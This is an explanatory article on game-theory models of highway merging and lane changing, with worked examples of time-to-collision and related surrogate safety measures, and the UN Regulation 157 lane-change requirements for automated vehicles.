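# Time-to-collision as a safety payoff in game models of merging and lane changing between automated and human drivers

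## Lane changing as a game between two drivers

In game-theoretic models of lane changing, two drivers compete for the same piece of road, and each chooses an action with the other's likely action in mind. Traffic engineers use these models to simulate motorways, and designers of automated vehicles have more recently used them to decide when a car should merge and when it should hold back. Each driver weighs the time a manoeuvre would save against its danger, so the modeller has to express danger as a number. Many modellers derive that number from time-to-collision (TTC), the time until two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed.

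Drivers spend little time changing lanes compared with following the car ahead, but in *Estimating the Social Gap with A Game Theory Model of Lane Changing*, Ji and Levinson attribute 5% of all crashes and 7% of road deaths to lane changes.

### The on-ramp merge

A car comes down a ramp into an acceleration lane, which runs beside the motorway for a limited distance and then ends. Its driver has to get close to motorway speed, find a space in the nearest through lane and move across before the acceleration lane ends. The car whose driver wants to change lane is the subject vehicle, and the lane it is heading for is the target lane. The nearest vehicle behind it in the target lane is the lag vehicle, and the nearest one ahead in that lane is the target-lane leader. A gap is the bumper-to-bumper distance between two vehicles along the road.

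Suppose the lag vehicle is 20 metres behind the subject vehicle and travelling 5 metres per second faster. If the subject vehicle changes lanes and neither driver changes speed, the cars collide four seconds later. If the lag driver instead slows steadily by 5 metres per second over the next two seconds, the gap shrinks by only 5 metres and then stays constant. The lag driver's response therefore determines whether the same lane change is dangerous or routine.

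Merging from an acceleration lane is a mandatory lane change, which the route forces on the driver. Drivers make discretionary lane changes for speed or comfort, usually to pass a slower vehicle. Any model of the choice should distinguish the two, because a driver who passes up a discretionary change loses only a little time, while one who keeps passing up gaps on an acceleration lane ends up stopped at the end of it. In *Estimation of Inter-Vehicle Gap Choice of Other Vehicles*, Sugimoto, Woo and colleagues cite Japan Trucking Association figures showing about twice as many fatal accidents during forced moves to the right as during overtaking. These are counts, so they don't show which manoeuvre is more dangerous per attempt.

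The older way to model a merge is gap acceptance. The subject driver has a smallest acceptable gap ahead and behind, and changes lanes as soon as both gaps are large enough. In many versions, the acceptable gap shrinks as the end of the lane approaches. The rule treats the lag vehicle only as a moving obstacle. *Performance comparison of lane-changing models for merging scenarios in traffic simulation* (Solernou, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple rule of this type, published by Gipps in 1986, as a baseline for testing game models. In that rule, the merging car looks for a safe gap and drivers on the main road do not help it.

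Real drivers sometimes slow down or change lanes to make room for a merging car, and sometimes close up to keep it out. Sugimoto and colleagues argue that leaving this interaction out of a model can produce collisions that real drivers would avoid, because the simulated merging car prioritises merging, the simulated motorway car prioritises keeping its current speed, and neither adjusts to the other. Gap acceptance has the advantages of being simple and, in Gipps's version, collision-free by design, but it can't represent a merge that succeeds because another driver made room.

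### Players, strategies and payoffs

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Those who choose are called players, and a strategy is a player's rule for choosing an action. A payoff is the number a player assigns to an outcome, which depends on both players' actions. Merging games are almost always non-zero-sum, which means that one driver's gain need not be the other's loss. For example, both lose in a crash. Most are also non-cooperative, which means that the drivers cannot make a binding agreement. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, reserve cooperative games for vehicles that communicate and coordinate, for instance by radio.

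Several cars are usually near a merge, but most models include only two drivers as players. Arbis and Dixit (2019), in *Game Theoretic Model for Lane Changing*, justify this by assuming that the interaction between the ramp driver and the motorway driver matters more than their interactions with surrounding vehicles. They also assume that both drivers decide at the same time, because neither has long to think.

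A table of payoffs, with a row for each of one player's actions and a column for each of the other's, describes the whole game. In this invented example, the subject driver can merge now or wait, and the lag driver can yield by slowing down or block by keeping the gap closed. The first number in each cell is the subject driver's payoff and the second is the lag driver's.

| | Lag driver yields | Lag driver blocks |
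|---|---|---|
| **Subject driver merges** | 4, −2 | −8, −8 |
| **Subject driver waits** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

The subject driver gains 4 by getting onto the motorway. The lag driver loses 2 by slowing down, whether or not the subject driver takes the space. If the subject driver merges while the lag driver blocks, someone has to brake or swerve very hard, and both lose 8.

The usual way to solve such a game is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Merge and yield is one equilibrium, because switching to waiting would drop the subject driver from 4 to 0, and switching to blocking would drop the lag driver from −2 to −8. Wait and block is another, because merging into a closed gap would drop the subject driver from 0 to −8, and yielding to a car that isn't merging would drop the lag driver from 0 to −2. In the other two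 cells, at least one driver would gain by switching.

Both of these are pure equilibria, in which each driver picks one action for certain. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each picks at random with fixed probabilities and neither can gain by changing their own. If the lag driver yields with probability q, merging gives the subject driver 4q − 8(1 − q) on average and waiting gives 0, so the two are equal when q is 2/3. If the subject driver merges with probability p, yielding gives the lag driver −2 and blocking gives −8p on average, so the two are equal when p is 1/4. At these probabilities, the bad outcome, merge and block, happens one time in twelve (1/4 × 1/3).

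This game has three equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't pick among them, which makes it hard to predict what will happen at a ramp. One solution is to let one driver move first. In a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, the leader commits to an action and the follower sees it and responds. Suppose the subject driver leads. If the subject driver merges, the lag driver yields, because −2 is better than −8, and the subject driver gets 4. If the subject driver waits, the lag driver blocks and the subject driver gets 0, so the subject driver merges. If the lag driver leads instead, blocking makes the subject driver wait and gives the lag driver 0, which is better than the −2 from yielding, so the lag driver blocks. With these payoffs, each driver does better by leading than by following, so the modeller's choice of leader largely determines the result.

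In the game so far, the drivers choose only once. In a repeated game they choose again at intervals, so a lag driver who starts by blocking can yield later. In traffic, the payoffs also change from round to round because the cars have moved. Solernou and colleagues put one-shot and repeated games into the same simulator. In a 2007 game by Liu and colleagues, the drivers play once, as soon as they come within 61 metres of each other. In a 2018 game by Yu, Tseng and Langari, they play every 0.3 seconds and take turns, with the merging driver reacting to the lag driver. In *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* (Kang and Rakha, 2020), they play every half second and payoffs accumulate from round to round. Solernou and colleagues applied a weight of 1.4 to this game, which makes the later rounds count for more.

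Comparing a game with real traffic also requires deciding what counts as an action. Arbis and Dixit used recorded vehicle paths from Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. They defined the decision moment as the instant when the rear of the ramp vehicle passes the front of the motorway vehicle, and they counted the motorway driver as giving way if the vehicle was decelerating at that moment by at least 0.25 metres per second squared. They used this threshold instead of zero because the recorded accelerations are noisy. Because the method infers intentions from trajectories, it would also count a driver who happened to be slowing for the car ahead as giving way.

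### Kita's merging and giving-way game

Ji and Levinson credit Hideyuki Kita, a traffic engineer at Tottori University in Japan, with bringing game theory to lane changing. In *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*, Kita (1999) objected that many earlier studies of merging had considered only how motorway traffic affects the merging car. The merging car also affects that traffic, since drivers in the outermost through lane often move over to let it in. Kita therefore modelled the pair as a two-person, non-zero-sum, non-cooperative game in which each driver forecasts the other's action and takes the best reply. "Giving way" here means changing to the adjacent lane, whereas in most later games, and in the table above, the lag driver yields by slowing down. The two actions need different payoffs because a driver who moves over must also consider traffic in a third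 lane.

*Game theoretical analysis of interaction between merging and through cars at on-ramps* (Kita, 1997), an earlier version presented at a conference, used mixed strategies explicitly. A pure equilibrium predicts that a given driver will merge, whereas a mixed one gives a probability, which an analyst can compare with the share of drivers who actually merged. Kita applied the model to videotaped traffic at an on-ramp merging section. The case study's stated aim is to understand behaviour at such sections, a more modest goal than forecasting individual merges.

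According to *A Game Theory Based Ramp Merging Strategy for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021), Kita used TTC as the safety payoff, the part of a payoff that scores how dangerous an outcome is, for each decision. Sugimoto and colleagues write that Kita calculated both players' payoffs from the TTCs of the merging car and four cars on the main road, so the payoffs depend on five vehicles. Arbis and Dixit describe a different input, the time the merging driver has left before the acceleration lane ends. These descriptions need not conflict, because the remaining distance divided by the car's speed is the TTC between the car and a stationary object at the end of the lane. Kita could therefore have used TTC to measure both the danger of merging and the pressure to merge.

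Kita's own project report, *ドライバー相互間の競合・協調行動に着目したミクロ交通解析* (roughly, "microscopic traffic analysis focusing on competition and cooperation between drivers"; Kita, Tanimoto and Fukuyama, 1998), supports the central place of TTC. It solves for the game's equilibria to find out how driving conditions, with TTC as the main example, shape each driver's decision. The researchers then extended the model from a single decision to the whole merging section, so that it gives when and where drivers merge or give way, and checked it against existing observations. They wanted to prevent accidents, and thought engineers could not design good countermeasures for ramps without a model of how crashes arise from drivers' dependence on one another.

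Kita, Tanimoto and Fukuyama returned to the problem in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Merging-Giveway Interaction* (2002), which presents a joint estimation model, in which both drivers' payoffs are fitted to the data together. Arbis and Dixit, who also fit their game this way, explain that payoffs fitted separately reflect individual decisions and miss the interaction. Their procedure starts from guessed probabilities of merging and giving way, fits the payoffs, calculates new probabilities from them, and repeats the last two steps until the values stop changing.

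Kang and Rakha criticise two of Kita's assumptions. One is perfect information, which in this literature usually means that each driver knows the other's options and payoffs (game theorists call this complete information). If the lag vehicle in the table were a loaded lorry whose driver assigned slowing down a penalty of 10 instead of 2, blocking would be the lorry driver's better choice whatever the subject driver did. A subject driver who still believed the penalty was 2 might merge, expecting the lorry to yield, and the two would end up in the worst cell although neither had reasoned incorrectly. Later modellers have relaxed the assumption in several ways, including quantal response equilibrium, in which drivers' beliefs about each other are right on average but subject to error.

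Time-to-collision also assumes constant speeds, which fits poorly with a merging lane, where drivers are meant to change speed. In the earlier example, the lag vehicle is 20 metres back and 5 metres per second faster. If the subject driver accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the speeds match after 2.5 seconds, with nearly 14 metres of the gap left. A payoff that holds both speeds fixed would score this merge as four seconds from a collision. The assumption simplifies the calculation and may cause little error over a second or so, but a merge takes longer.

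### Why the game needs a number for safety

The −8 in the table is each driver's payoff when the subject driver merges and the lag driver blocks. For the subject driver it combines a gain of 4 for getting onto the motorway with a penalty of 12 for danger, and for the lag driver it is all danger. Without the danger penalties, merging would give the subject driver 4 rather than 0 whatever the lag driver did, and blocking would give the lag driver 0 rather than −2 whatever the subject driver did. The only equilibrium would then be merge and block, which puts two cars in one space. The same happens whenever the subject driver's penalty is below 4 and the lag driver's is below 2. If the payoff for merge and block is instead −20 for both drivers, the chance of that outcome in the mixed equilibrium falls from one in twelve to one in sixty. The model also needs a payoff for time, because if neither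 driver cared about time, neither would lose anything by waiting or yielding, and they would have hardly any conflict to resolve. Ji and Levinson describe the trade-off as greed for saved time against fear of a crash, and a modeller who wants to weigh one against the other has to measure both on a common scale.

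## What time-to-collision measures

Time-to-collision describes two vehicles in one lane at a single instant. *Can listening to more neighbours help CAVs be faster and safer?* (2023), a study of connected automated vehicles, uses the standard formula for a follower and the leader ahead of it:

TTC = (leader's position − follower's position − leader's length) ÷ (follower's speed − leader's speed)

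If both positions are measured at the front bumper, subtracting the leader's length from the distance between them gives the gap. The denominator is the closing speed. The formula applies only when the follower is faster. At equal speeds the denominator is zero, and when the leader is faster the gap grows, so the vehicles would not collide.

In a merge, the subject vehicle becomes the leader and the lag vehicle the follower. Suppose the lag vehicle's front bumper is at the 100-metre mark and its speed is 30 metres per second. The subject vehicle is 4.5 metres long, with its front bumper at 124.5 metres and a speed of 25 metres per second. The gap is 124.5 − 100 − 4.5 = 20 metres and the closing speed is 5 metres per second, which gives the same 4 seconds as the earlier on-ramp example. Other gaps and closing speeds give these values:

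| Gap | Closing at 1 m/s | Closing at 2 m/s | Closing at 5 m/s | Closing at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10 m** | 10 s | 5 s | 2 s | 1 s |
| **20 m** | 20 s | 10 s | 4 s | 2 s |
| **40 m** | 40 s | 20 s | 8 s | 4 s |

Halving the gap halves TTC, and so does doubling the closing speed. Small errors in speed therefore matter most when the vehicles are closing slowly. With a 20-metre gap and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, an error of ±0.5 metres per second puts TTC between 3.6 and 4.4 seconds. If the closing speed is 1 metre per second, the same error puts it between 13 and 40 seconds. *hia-gat* (2026), a model that predicts conflicts on freeways, leaves out pairs closing at 0.5 feet per second or less. At a 20-metre gap, this cutoff excludes only TTCs above two minutes.

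The formula uses only the difference between the speeds, so a car doing 10 metres per second behind one doing 5 has the same time-to-collision of 4 seconds as the motorway pair, although a crash at motorway speed could be much worse.

### Inverse time-to-collision

Many researchers use the inverse of TTC, the closing speed divided by the gap. For the merging pair, this is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 per second, and a higher value means more danger. *Understanding widely scattered traffic flows, the capacity drop, platoons, and times-to-collision* plots the inverse because it stays finite when the speeds are equal and spreads out the short times that matter most. A drop in TTC from 20 seconds to 10 raises the inverse by 0.05 per second, while a drop from 2 seconds to 1 raises it by 0.5.

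Inverse TTC also gives more sensible averages. If one encounter has a TTC of 2 seconds and another has a TTC of 200, their mean TTC is 101 seconds, which makes the pair look harmless. Their mean inverse TTC is about 0.25 per second, equivalent to a TTC of about 4 seconds.

Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Comparative assessment of safety indicators for vehicle trajectories on highways*, checked that the inverse of time-to-collision rises with closing speed and falls with spacing, as a measure of risk should. They note that designers of adaptive cruise control use it widely. Its drawback is that it grows without limit as the gap shrinks to zero, so a controller must cap it.

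### From near misses to a scale of danger

TTC comes from the study of traffic conflicts. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) calls an encounter a conflict if the two road users will probably collide unless one of them takes evasive action. According to FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, a 2009 summary of its conflict-analysis software, engineers have studied conflicts since the late 1960s, traditionally by sending trained observers to record them at intersections. Conflicts are useful to study because crashes are so rare and random that a dangerous junction can take years to stand out in police records, and a planned junction has no records.

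Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time remaining until two vehicles collide if they "continue at their present speed and on the same path". Hayward (1972) proposed it in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger* as a scale for detecting near misses by measurement. Hou, List and Guo (2014), in *New Algorithms for Computing the Time-to-Collision in Freeway Traffic Simulation Models*, quote this condition from Hayward and credit Christer Hydén, a Swedish conflict researcher, with suggesting that a lower TTC means a more severe conflict.

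TTC is now one of many surrogate safety measures, quantities that analysts compute from vehicle movements and use in place of crash counts. According to Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues, such a measure is useful when the events it picks up happen more often than crashes, can be observed in ordinary traffic, and reflect how crashes come about. Antonsson (2022), in *A General Measure of Collision Hazard in Traffic*, objects on ethical grounds to judging automated vehicles by collision statistics, because people have to be hurt before the statistics exist. Antonsson works for a company with its own hazard measure to promote, but the objection applies whichever measure replaces crash counts.

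*Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* treats TTC and similar surrogate measures as indicators of how severe a conflict is under stated assumptions, and warns against reading them as crash probabilities. A TTC of 2 seconds doesn't mean that a crash is twice as likely as at 4 seconds.

### What a driver can see

Drivers cannot directly measure the gap or the closing speed, but the ratio of the two is visible in how fast the image of the vehicle ahead grows relative to its size. A car 1.8 metres wide and 20 metres ahead fills an angle of about 0.09 radians. If the gap is closing at 5 metres per second, that angle grows by 0.0225 radians per second, or 0.25 of its current size per second. This proportional growth rate is the inverse TTC, which makes the TTC 4 seconds. The vehicle's width cancels out, so a lorry 2.5 metres wide at the same distance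 and closing speed fills a larger angle, but its image also grows by a quarter per second.

The psychologist David Lee based a theory of braking on this relationship in 1976. *Highway traffic data* (2019), an analysis of recorded motorway traffic, also links inverse TTC to the expansion of the visual angle. In *Time related measures for modelling risk in driver behaviour*, van der Horst reports several studies that suggest drivers use TTC directly to control a vehicle. Hou and colleagues add that drivers can rely on TTC both in deciding to brake and in controlling their braking. They also describe an experiment on last-second braking and steering in which drivers approached a dummy lead vehicle. The drivers responded at a threshold of inverse TTC that fell steadily as their speed increased, so faster drivers reacted at longer TTCs.

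In laboratory and field studies, drivers judged the time to reach a stationary object well when it was two or three seconds away, but systematically underestimated longer times. A lag driver might therefore perceive a true TTC of 6 seconds in a merge as shorter. This is a reason to be careful with game models that give both drivers an exact TTC, especially at longer values.

### Thresholds and exposure

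The threshold below which a TTC counts as dangerous varies between sources. FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)* (2008), a software user manual, gives a default of 1.5 seconds. *Video-to-Text Pedestrian Monitoring (VTPM)* (2024), which monitors pedestrians and turning vehicles, classifies a TTC under 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict and one from 1.5 to 3 seconds as a slight conflict. *Modified DDPG car-following model with a real-world human driving experience* (2021), a study of a car-following controller trained by reinforcement learning, uses 2 seconds, citing Minderhoud and Bovy. SUMO's *SSM Device*, a logging tool in a traffic simulator, has a default of 3 seconds.

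*Can listening to more neighbours help CAVs be faster and safer?* reports that existing studies use time-to-collision thresholds of 1 to 3 seconds, and uses 1.5 seconds for human-driven vehicles and 0.75 for automated ones. The lower threshold presumably reflects an automated vehicle's faster reactions. With these thresholds, an automated follower can reach half the time-to-collision of a human-driven one before the encounter counts as risky, so differences in conflict counts between the two types partly reflect the different thresholds.

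None of these numbers marks a point where danger begins. *Highway traffic data* cites a test-track experiment in which 64 initially distracted drivers were alerted at a TTC of 2.1 seconds, and only a quarter of them avoided the collision. They were travelling at about 55 kilometres per hour, 33 metres from the object ahead, which implies that it was stationary or nearly so. An attentive driver closing slowly on a moving car could avoid a collision much more easily at the same TTC.

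TTC changes from moment to moment, so analysts usually describe an encounter by its lowest value, the minimum TTC. *Modified DDPG car-following model with a real-world human driving experience* compares four followers behind the same recorded lead vehicle. The minimum TTC was 0.48 seconds for a controller trained without human data, 1.73 for the real driver, 1.98 for a standard car-following formula, and 3.37 for the controller that also learned from human driving. The real driver's minimum counts as safety-critical under a 2-second threshold but not as a conflict under FHWA's default.

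The minimum records how bad the worst moment was, and nothing about how long the danger lasted. Suppose the lag driver from the merging example does nothing for two seconds, then slows by 2.5 metres per second squared until the speeds match. While neither speed changes, TTC falls by one second every second, from 4 to 2. Once the driver brakes, it starts to climb, so the minimum is 2 seconds. Two further measures, both common in simulation studies, deal with duration:

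- **Time-exposed TTC** is the total time that TTC spends below a threshold. With a 3-second threshold, this encounter scores about 2.2 seconds.
- **Time-integrated TTC** also counts how far below the threshold TTC goes. At each instant, the analyst takes the threshold minus the current TTC and adds up the differences over time. Here the total is about 1.4 seconds squared.

*A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment* (2020), a study of road hazard warnings, credits the time-integrated version of time-to-collision to Minderhoud and Bovy in 2001 and sums it over all the vehicles in a simulation. This total grows with the number of vehicles and the length of the run, so comparisons are fair only between simulations with similar traffic.

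A second lag driver might also wait two seconds but then brake twice as hard. The minimum time-to-collision is again 2 seconds, but the time below the threshold falls to about 1.4 seconds and the integrated score to about 0.8. The driver who brakes harder does better on both exposure measures, and neither accounts for the trouble this could cause for the vehicle behind. These measures show how long a pair of vehicles stayed close to a collision, but little about how the drivers avoided it.

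### Time headway and Vogel's distinction

Time headway is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the follower's own speed. The lag vehicle, 20 metres behind and travelling at 30 metres per second, has a time headway of 0.67 seconds and a TTC of 4 seconds. Headway is the time the follower would take to hit the leader if the leader stopped instantly, whereas TTC is calculated with the leader continuing at its present speed.

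SWOV, the Dutch road safety research institute, explains the usual advice to keep a two-second headway by drivers' reaction times. Two seconds is enough for most drivers on a motorway to avoid hitting the vehicle in front, though many keep less. *Probabilistic Uncertainty-Aware Risk Spot Detector for Naturalistic Driving* (2023) uses an average reaction time of about one second. It also points out that headway always indicates more danger than time-to-collision. Both divide the same distance by a speed, but time-to-collision uses the closing speed, which is lower than the follower's own speed as long as the leader is moving forward, so it gives a longer time.

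In a 2003 comparison, Katja Vogel argued that headway and TTC indicate different kinds of danger. *Vehicle Following Distance Violation Detection with City Surveillance Cameras* restates her argument that a short headway marks a potentially dangerous situation even when TTC is undefined, whereas a small TTC marks a conflict already under way. When two cars are 15 metres apart and both travelling at 30 metres per second, their half-second headway is already dangerous, but TTC is undefined because the gap isn't closing. If the leader then brakes at 5 metres per second squared and the follower takes two seconds to respond, the gap shrinks to 5 metres, the closing speed reaches 10 metres per second, and TTC is half a second.

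On a ramp, TTC can be short even when headway is the recommended 2 seconds. For example, a subject vehicle that has run out of acceleration lane may merge at 10 metres per second, 60 metres ahead of a lag vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second. The headway is 2 seconds, but TTC is only 3 seconds and falling.

Hou and colleagues cite field data in which headway and TTC were independent, and conclude that one cannot replace the other. The two can't be completely independent, because a pair of cars with a TTC of 1.5 seconds must have a headway shorter than that. Independence is more plausible in ordinary following, where most drivers roughly match the speed of the car ahead and a short headway is a poor indicator of whether the follower is closing in.

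In merging games, the main concern is a short headway with no TTC. If a subject vehicle cuts in 5 metres ahead of the lag vehicle and both are travelling at 30 m/s, the lag vehicle has a headway of a sixth of a second. Because their speeds are equal, a safety payoff based only on the TTC between them would show no danger.

### Post-encroachment time

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving at it. The *HERMES* paper (2026), which presents a model for predicting conflicts at signalised intersections, traces PET to Cooper in 1984. PET is normally observed once per encounter, after the event, while TTC is a forecast that an analyst can recompute at every instant. PET can also be measured when the vehicles were never going to collide. Borsos, Farah and colleagues note in *Are collision and crossing course surrogate safety indicators transferable?*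 that TTC requires a collision course, yet road users who are not strictly on one sometimes take evasive action as if they were.

*PRISA* (2026), which assesses intersections with roadside laser sensors, follows the common practice of using TTC for rear-end encounters and PET for paths that cross, diverge or merge. A lane change fits both groups because the paths merge and then one vehicle follows the other.

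To apply PET to a lane change, Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues draw an imaginary line across the road where the subject vehicle's path crosses the lane marking. They then predict when each vehicle will reach the line if it keeps its speed, and take the difference. Counting from the moment the subject vehicle's rear bumper clears the line, the lag vehicle in the example has 20 metres to cover at 30 metres per second, so PET is 0.67 seconds, the same as its time headway. If the lag vehicle keeps its speed, PET in a merge is essentially the headway at the moment of entry and, like headway, does not account for the difference between the two speeds.

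The default thresholds for PET differ even more than those for TTC, at 5 seconds in FHWA's software and 2 seconds in SUMO, so the two programs would produce very different conflict counts from the same merge. SUMO also defines TTC differently where two routes merge. If the first vehicle is due to clear the conflict area before the second arrives, there is no TTC. Otherwise, TTC is the second vehicle's distance to the area divided by its current speed. In that case, a second vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second, 30 metres from the merge point, has a TTC of 1 second, whatever the first vehicle's speed. On an acceleration lane, the two vehicles travel in neighbouring lanes, and according to SUMO's documentation, the tool ignores conflicts with traffic in neighbouring lanes.

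## The vehicles a lane change must be checked against

A driver changing lanes has to fit between vehicles in one lane while getting clear of those in another. Usually four neighbours matter, the nearest ahead and behind in each lane, and on a road with a third lane there may be a fifth. In the running example, the subject vehicle travels at 25 m/s and has these neighbours:

| Neighbour | Gap | Speed | Closing speed | TTC |
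|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target-lane leader** | 30 m ahead | 23 m/s | 2 m/s | 15 s |
| **Lag vehicle** | 20 m behind | 30 m/s | 5 m/s | 4 s |
| **Current-lane leader** | 25 m ahead | 20 m/s | 5 m/s | 5 s |
| **Current-lane follower** | 40 m behind | 27 m/s | 2 m/s | 20 s |

Every car is 4.5 metres long, and the lane change takes 5 seconds, which is fairly slow. *Time-to-Collision-Aware Lane-Change Strategy Based on Potential Field and Cubic Polynomial* (2023) cites a finding that about 93% of observed drivers finish in under 5 seconds and more than half take around 3.5 seconds.

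*Collision Avoidance Analysis for Lane Changing and Merging* (Jula, Kosmatopoulos and Ioannou, 1999) covers all four neighbours on a two-lane highway. For each one, it works out which types of collision are possible, when each could happen, and how much initial space the subject vehicle needs to avoid it. The analysis is not game-theoretic, because the neighbours keep to their lanes and do not react to the subject vehicle.

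### Vehicles in the target lane

The subject vehicle can run into the back of the target-lane leader after moving over, or hit the leader's side or rear corner if it moves over too early. Neither can happen if the subject vehicle stays in its lane, or before its front corner reaches the line along the leader's near side, which takes about 2.8 seconds in Jula and colleagues' simulation of a 5-second lane change. A subject vehicle that is 2 m/s slower than the leader could therefore start moving over while the two still overlap lengthwise by up to 5.6 metres, because the leader would pull clear in time. In the running example, the subject vehicle is 2 m/s faster, so the gap falls from 30 metres to 20 by the end of the lane change, and the driver then has ten seconds to slow down by 2 m/s.

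The lag vehicle can run into the back of the subject vehicle, or the subject vehicle can move sideways into the lag vehicle. After 2.8 seconds the 20-metre gap has shrunk to 6 metres, which leaves a TTC of 1.2 seconds. If the lag driver doesn't slow down, the cars collide after 4 seconds, before the lane change is complete. If the subject vehicle waits instead, the lag vehicle passes it and is fully clear after 5.8 seconds.

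*Gap Acceptance During Lane Changes by Large-Truck Drivers* (2017) found 13 left lane changes in which TTC was below 4 seconds when the truck changed lanes. All the collision-avoidance manoeuvres it detected came from this group, and no right lane change had a TTC that short. The sample is small, but it suggests that a lag TTC of 4 seconds is near the lower limit of what real drivers accept without trouble.

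The subject driver could accelerate instead of relying on the lag driver to slow. Jula and colleagues also considered a subject vehicle that changes speed steadily over ten seconds until it matches the other vehicle. The gap then closes at an average of half the initial closing speed, so the subject vehicle needs 5 × 10 ÷ 2 = 25 metres to the lag vehicle, but it has only 20. Matching speeds in 7 seconds would use only 17.5 metres. But the target-lane leader is travelling at 23 m/s, and a subject vehicle speeding up from 25 to 30 m/s over 7 seconds would gain 31.5 metres on it, more than the 30 metres available. The subject driver cannot match the speeds of both vehicles, so the lag driver has to slow down for this merge to work.

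The lag driver has to slow down even if the subject vehicle stays in its lane. The lag vehicle is 54.5 metres behind the target-lane leader (gaps of 20 and 30 metres plus the subject vehicle's 4.5-metre length) and closing on it at 7 m/s, so without braking it would hit the leader in 7.8 seconds. The merge makes the lag driver brake earlier, but the driver gives up less by yielding than a calculation with only two vehicles would suggest.

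For automated vehicles, the check on the lag vehicle is also a legal requirement. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, limits how hard an automated vehicle may make an approaching vehicle brake. In an ordinary lane change the limit is 3 m/s². The braking is counted from 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre starts if the automated vehicle has already had the approaching vehicle in full view for at least a second while moving sideways, and from 1.4 seconds otherwise. The distance between the two must never fall below what the automated vehicle covers in one second. At 25 m/s that is 25 metres, so the running example's 20-metre gap is too short. With the shorter delay, the lag vehicle would have to start about 31 metres back, at a TTC of 6.2 seconds, because it would close 2 metres during the delay and 4 while braking.

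If the lag vehicle is no faster than the automated one, the regulation still requires a gap equal to the distance the lag vehicle covers in one second, which rules out the earlier example of a 5-metre cut-in at equal speeds. If the sensors detect no vehicle, the system must assume that one is just beyond its rearward range, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or 160 km/h, whichever is lower. With a 130 km/h limit, a subject vehicle at 25 m/s would need to detect vehicles about 96 metres behind it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) reports that UN members have since adopted an amendment limiting ordinary automated lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle an approaching vehicle's speed.

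### Vehicles in the current lane

Before the lane change and during its first half, the subject vehicle can run into the back of the current-lane leader. Jula and colleagues rule out a sideswipe here, but the subject vehicle's front corner can still clip the leader as the subject vehicle pulls out. A car 1.8 metres wide has to move 1.8 metres sideways to clear an equally wide car directly ahead. That is about half a lane, so the danger ends roughly 2.5 seconds into the manoeuvre, when 12.5 metres of the original 25 remain. Hesitating reduces this margin. The planner in *Time-to-Collision-Aware Lane-Change Strategy* brakes first if TTC is below 2.7 seconds, a threshold taken from a commercial collision-warning system. In the running example, a driver who held 25 m/s would reach that threshold in 2.3 seconds.

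The follower in the current lane can hit the subject vehicle from behind until the subject vehicle's rear corner has left the lane. At a closing speed of 2 m/s, the follower gains at most 10 metres during the lane change, so it does not prevent the subject vehicle from merging now.

The current-lane follower becomes a concern if the subject vehicle waits, because the subject driver then has to slow from 25 to 20 m/s to avoid the current-lane leader. Braking at 1 m/s² for five seconds is enough, with 12.5 metres to spare. But if the follower's speed doesn't change, it is now 17.5 metres behind and closing at 7 m/s, so its TTC has dropped from 20 seconds to 2.5. Slowing down also makes the next merge harder. If the next vehicle in the target lane is doing 30 m/s, it closes on the subject vehicle at 10 m/s instead of 5, so the same 4-second TTC requires a gap of 40 metres.

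If the subject vehicle changes lanes, the follower will be 69.5 metres behind the current-lane leader and closing at 7 m/s, so its driver may want to change lanes too. *Exploring the stimulative effect on following drivers in a consecutive lane-change* (2022) examines cases where a driver changes lanes right after the vehicle ahead. To do this here, the follower would need a gap behind the subject vehicle, where the lag vehicle is.

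### A vehicle two lanes over

Suppose a car in a third lane, beyond the target lane, is level with the subject vehicle and also travelling at 25 m/s. If both drivers saw the same space in the target lane and started moving into it, they would sideswipe each other around the middle of the manoeuvre. The TTC formula would give no value, because the cars have no gap between them along the road and no closing speed. The four checks would not detect the other car either, because it is in neither the subject vehicle's current lane nor its target lane when the driver looks. Jula and colleagues leave the three-lane case as an extension.

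Under UN Regulation 157, an automated vehicle may start a lane change only if it expects the space it is moving into to stay free throughout. The regulation gives the example of a vehicle two lanes over heading for the same space. The system has to judge whether the space will stay free from the other vehicle's indicator, its motion and the surrounding traffic. Where it cannot detect indicators, it must generally treat an approaching vehicle in the lane next to the target lane as if it were already in the target lane. If the subject vehicle waits, the other vehicle completes its move and becomes the new leader or lag vehicle in the target lane, and the subject driver has to check again.

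### Time-to-collision across lanes

The target-lane TTCs of 15 seconds and 4 seconds are hypothetical. The lag vehicle is in a different lane from the subject vehicle and will drive past if neither driver does anything. The modeller gets the 4 seconds by calculating TTC as if the subject vehicle were already in the target lane at its present speed. The current-lane TTCs of 5 seconds and 20 seconds need no such assumption, because those collisions will happen unless a driver acts.

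Time-to-collision (TTC) between vehicles in different lanes can be low without a collision being close. In a simulation in *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026), an automated vehicle had to avoid a car moving into its lane. Its minimum TTC was 3.9 seconds when it braked and 1.3 seconds when it moved sideways, and there was no collision in either case.

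The result also depends on when the modeller calculates TTC. In the running example, the lag TTC is 4 seconds when the subject driver decides and about 2 seconds when the front wheel crosses the lane marking. When a vehicle cuts in on an automated vehicle, UN Regulation 157 uses the TTC at the moment the intruding vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 metres past the marking. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision if TTC is then longer than the closing speed divided by 12, plus 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 5 m/s the limit is 0.77 seconds, so an automated lag vehicle would have to avoid the subject vehicle, provided that the sideways movement had been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the subject vehicle kept its speed.

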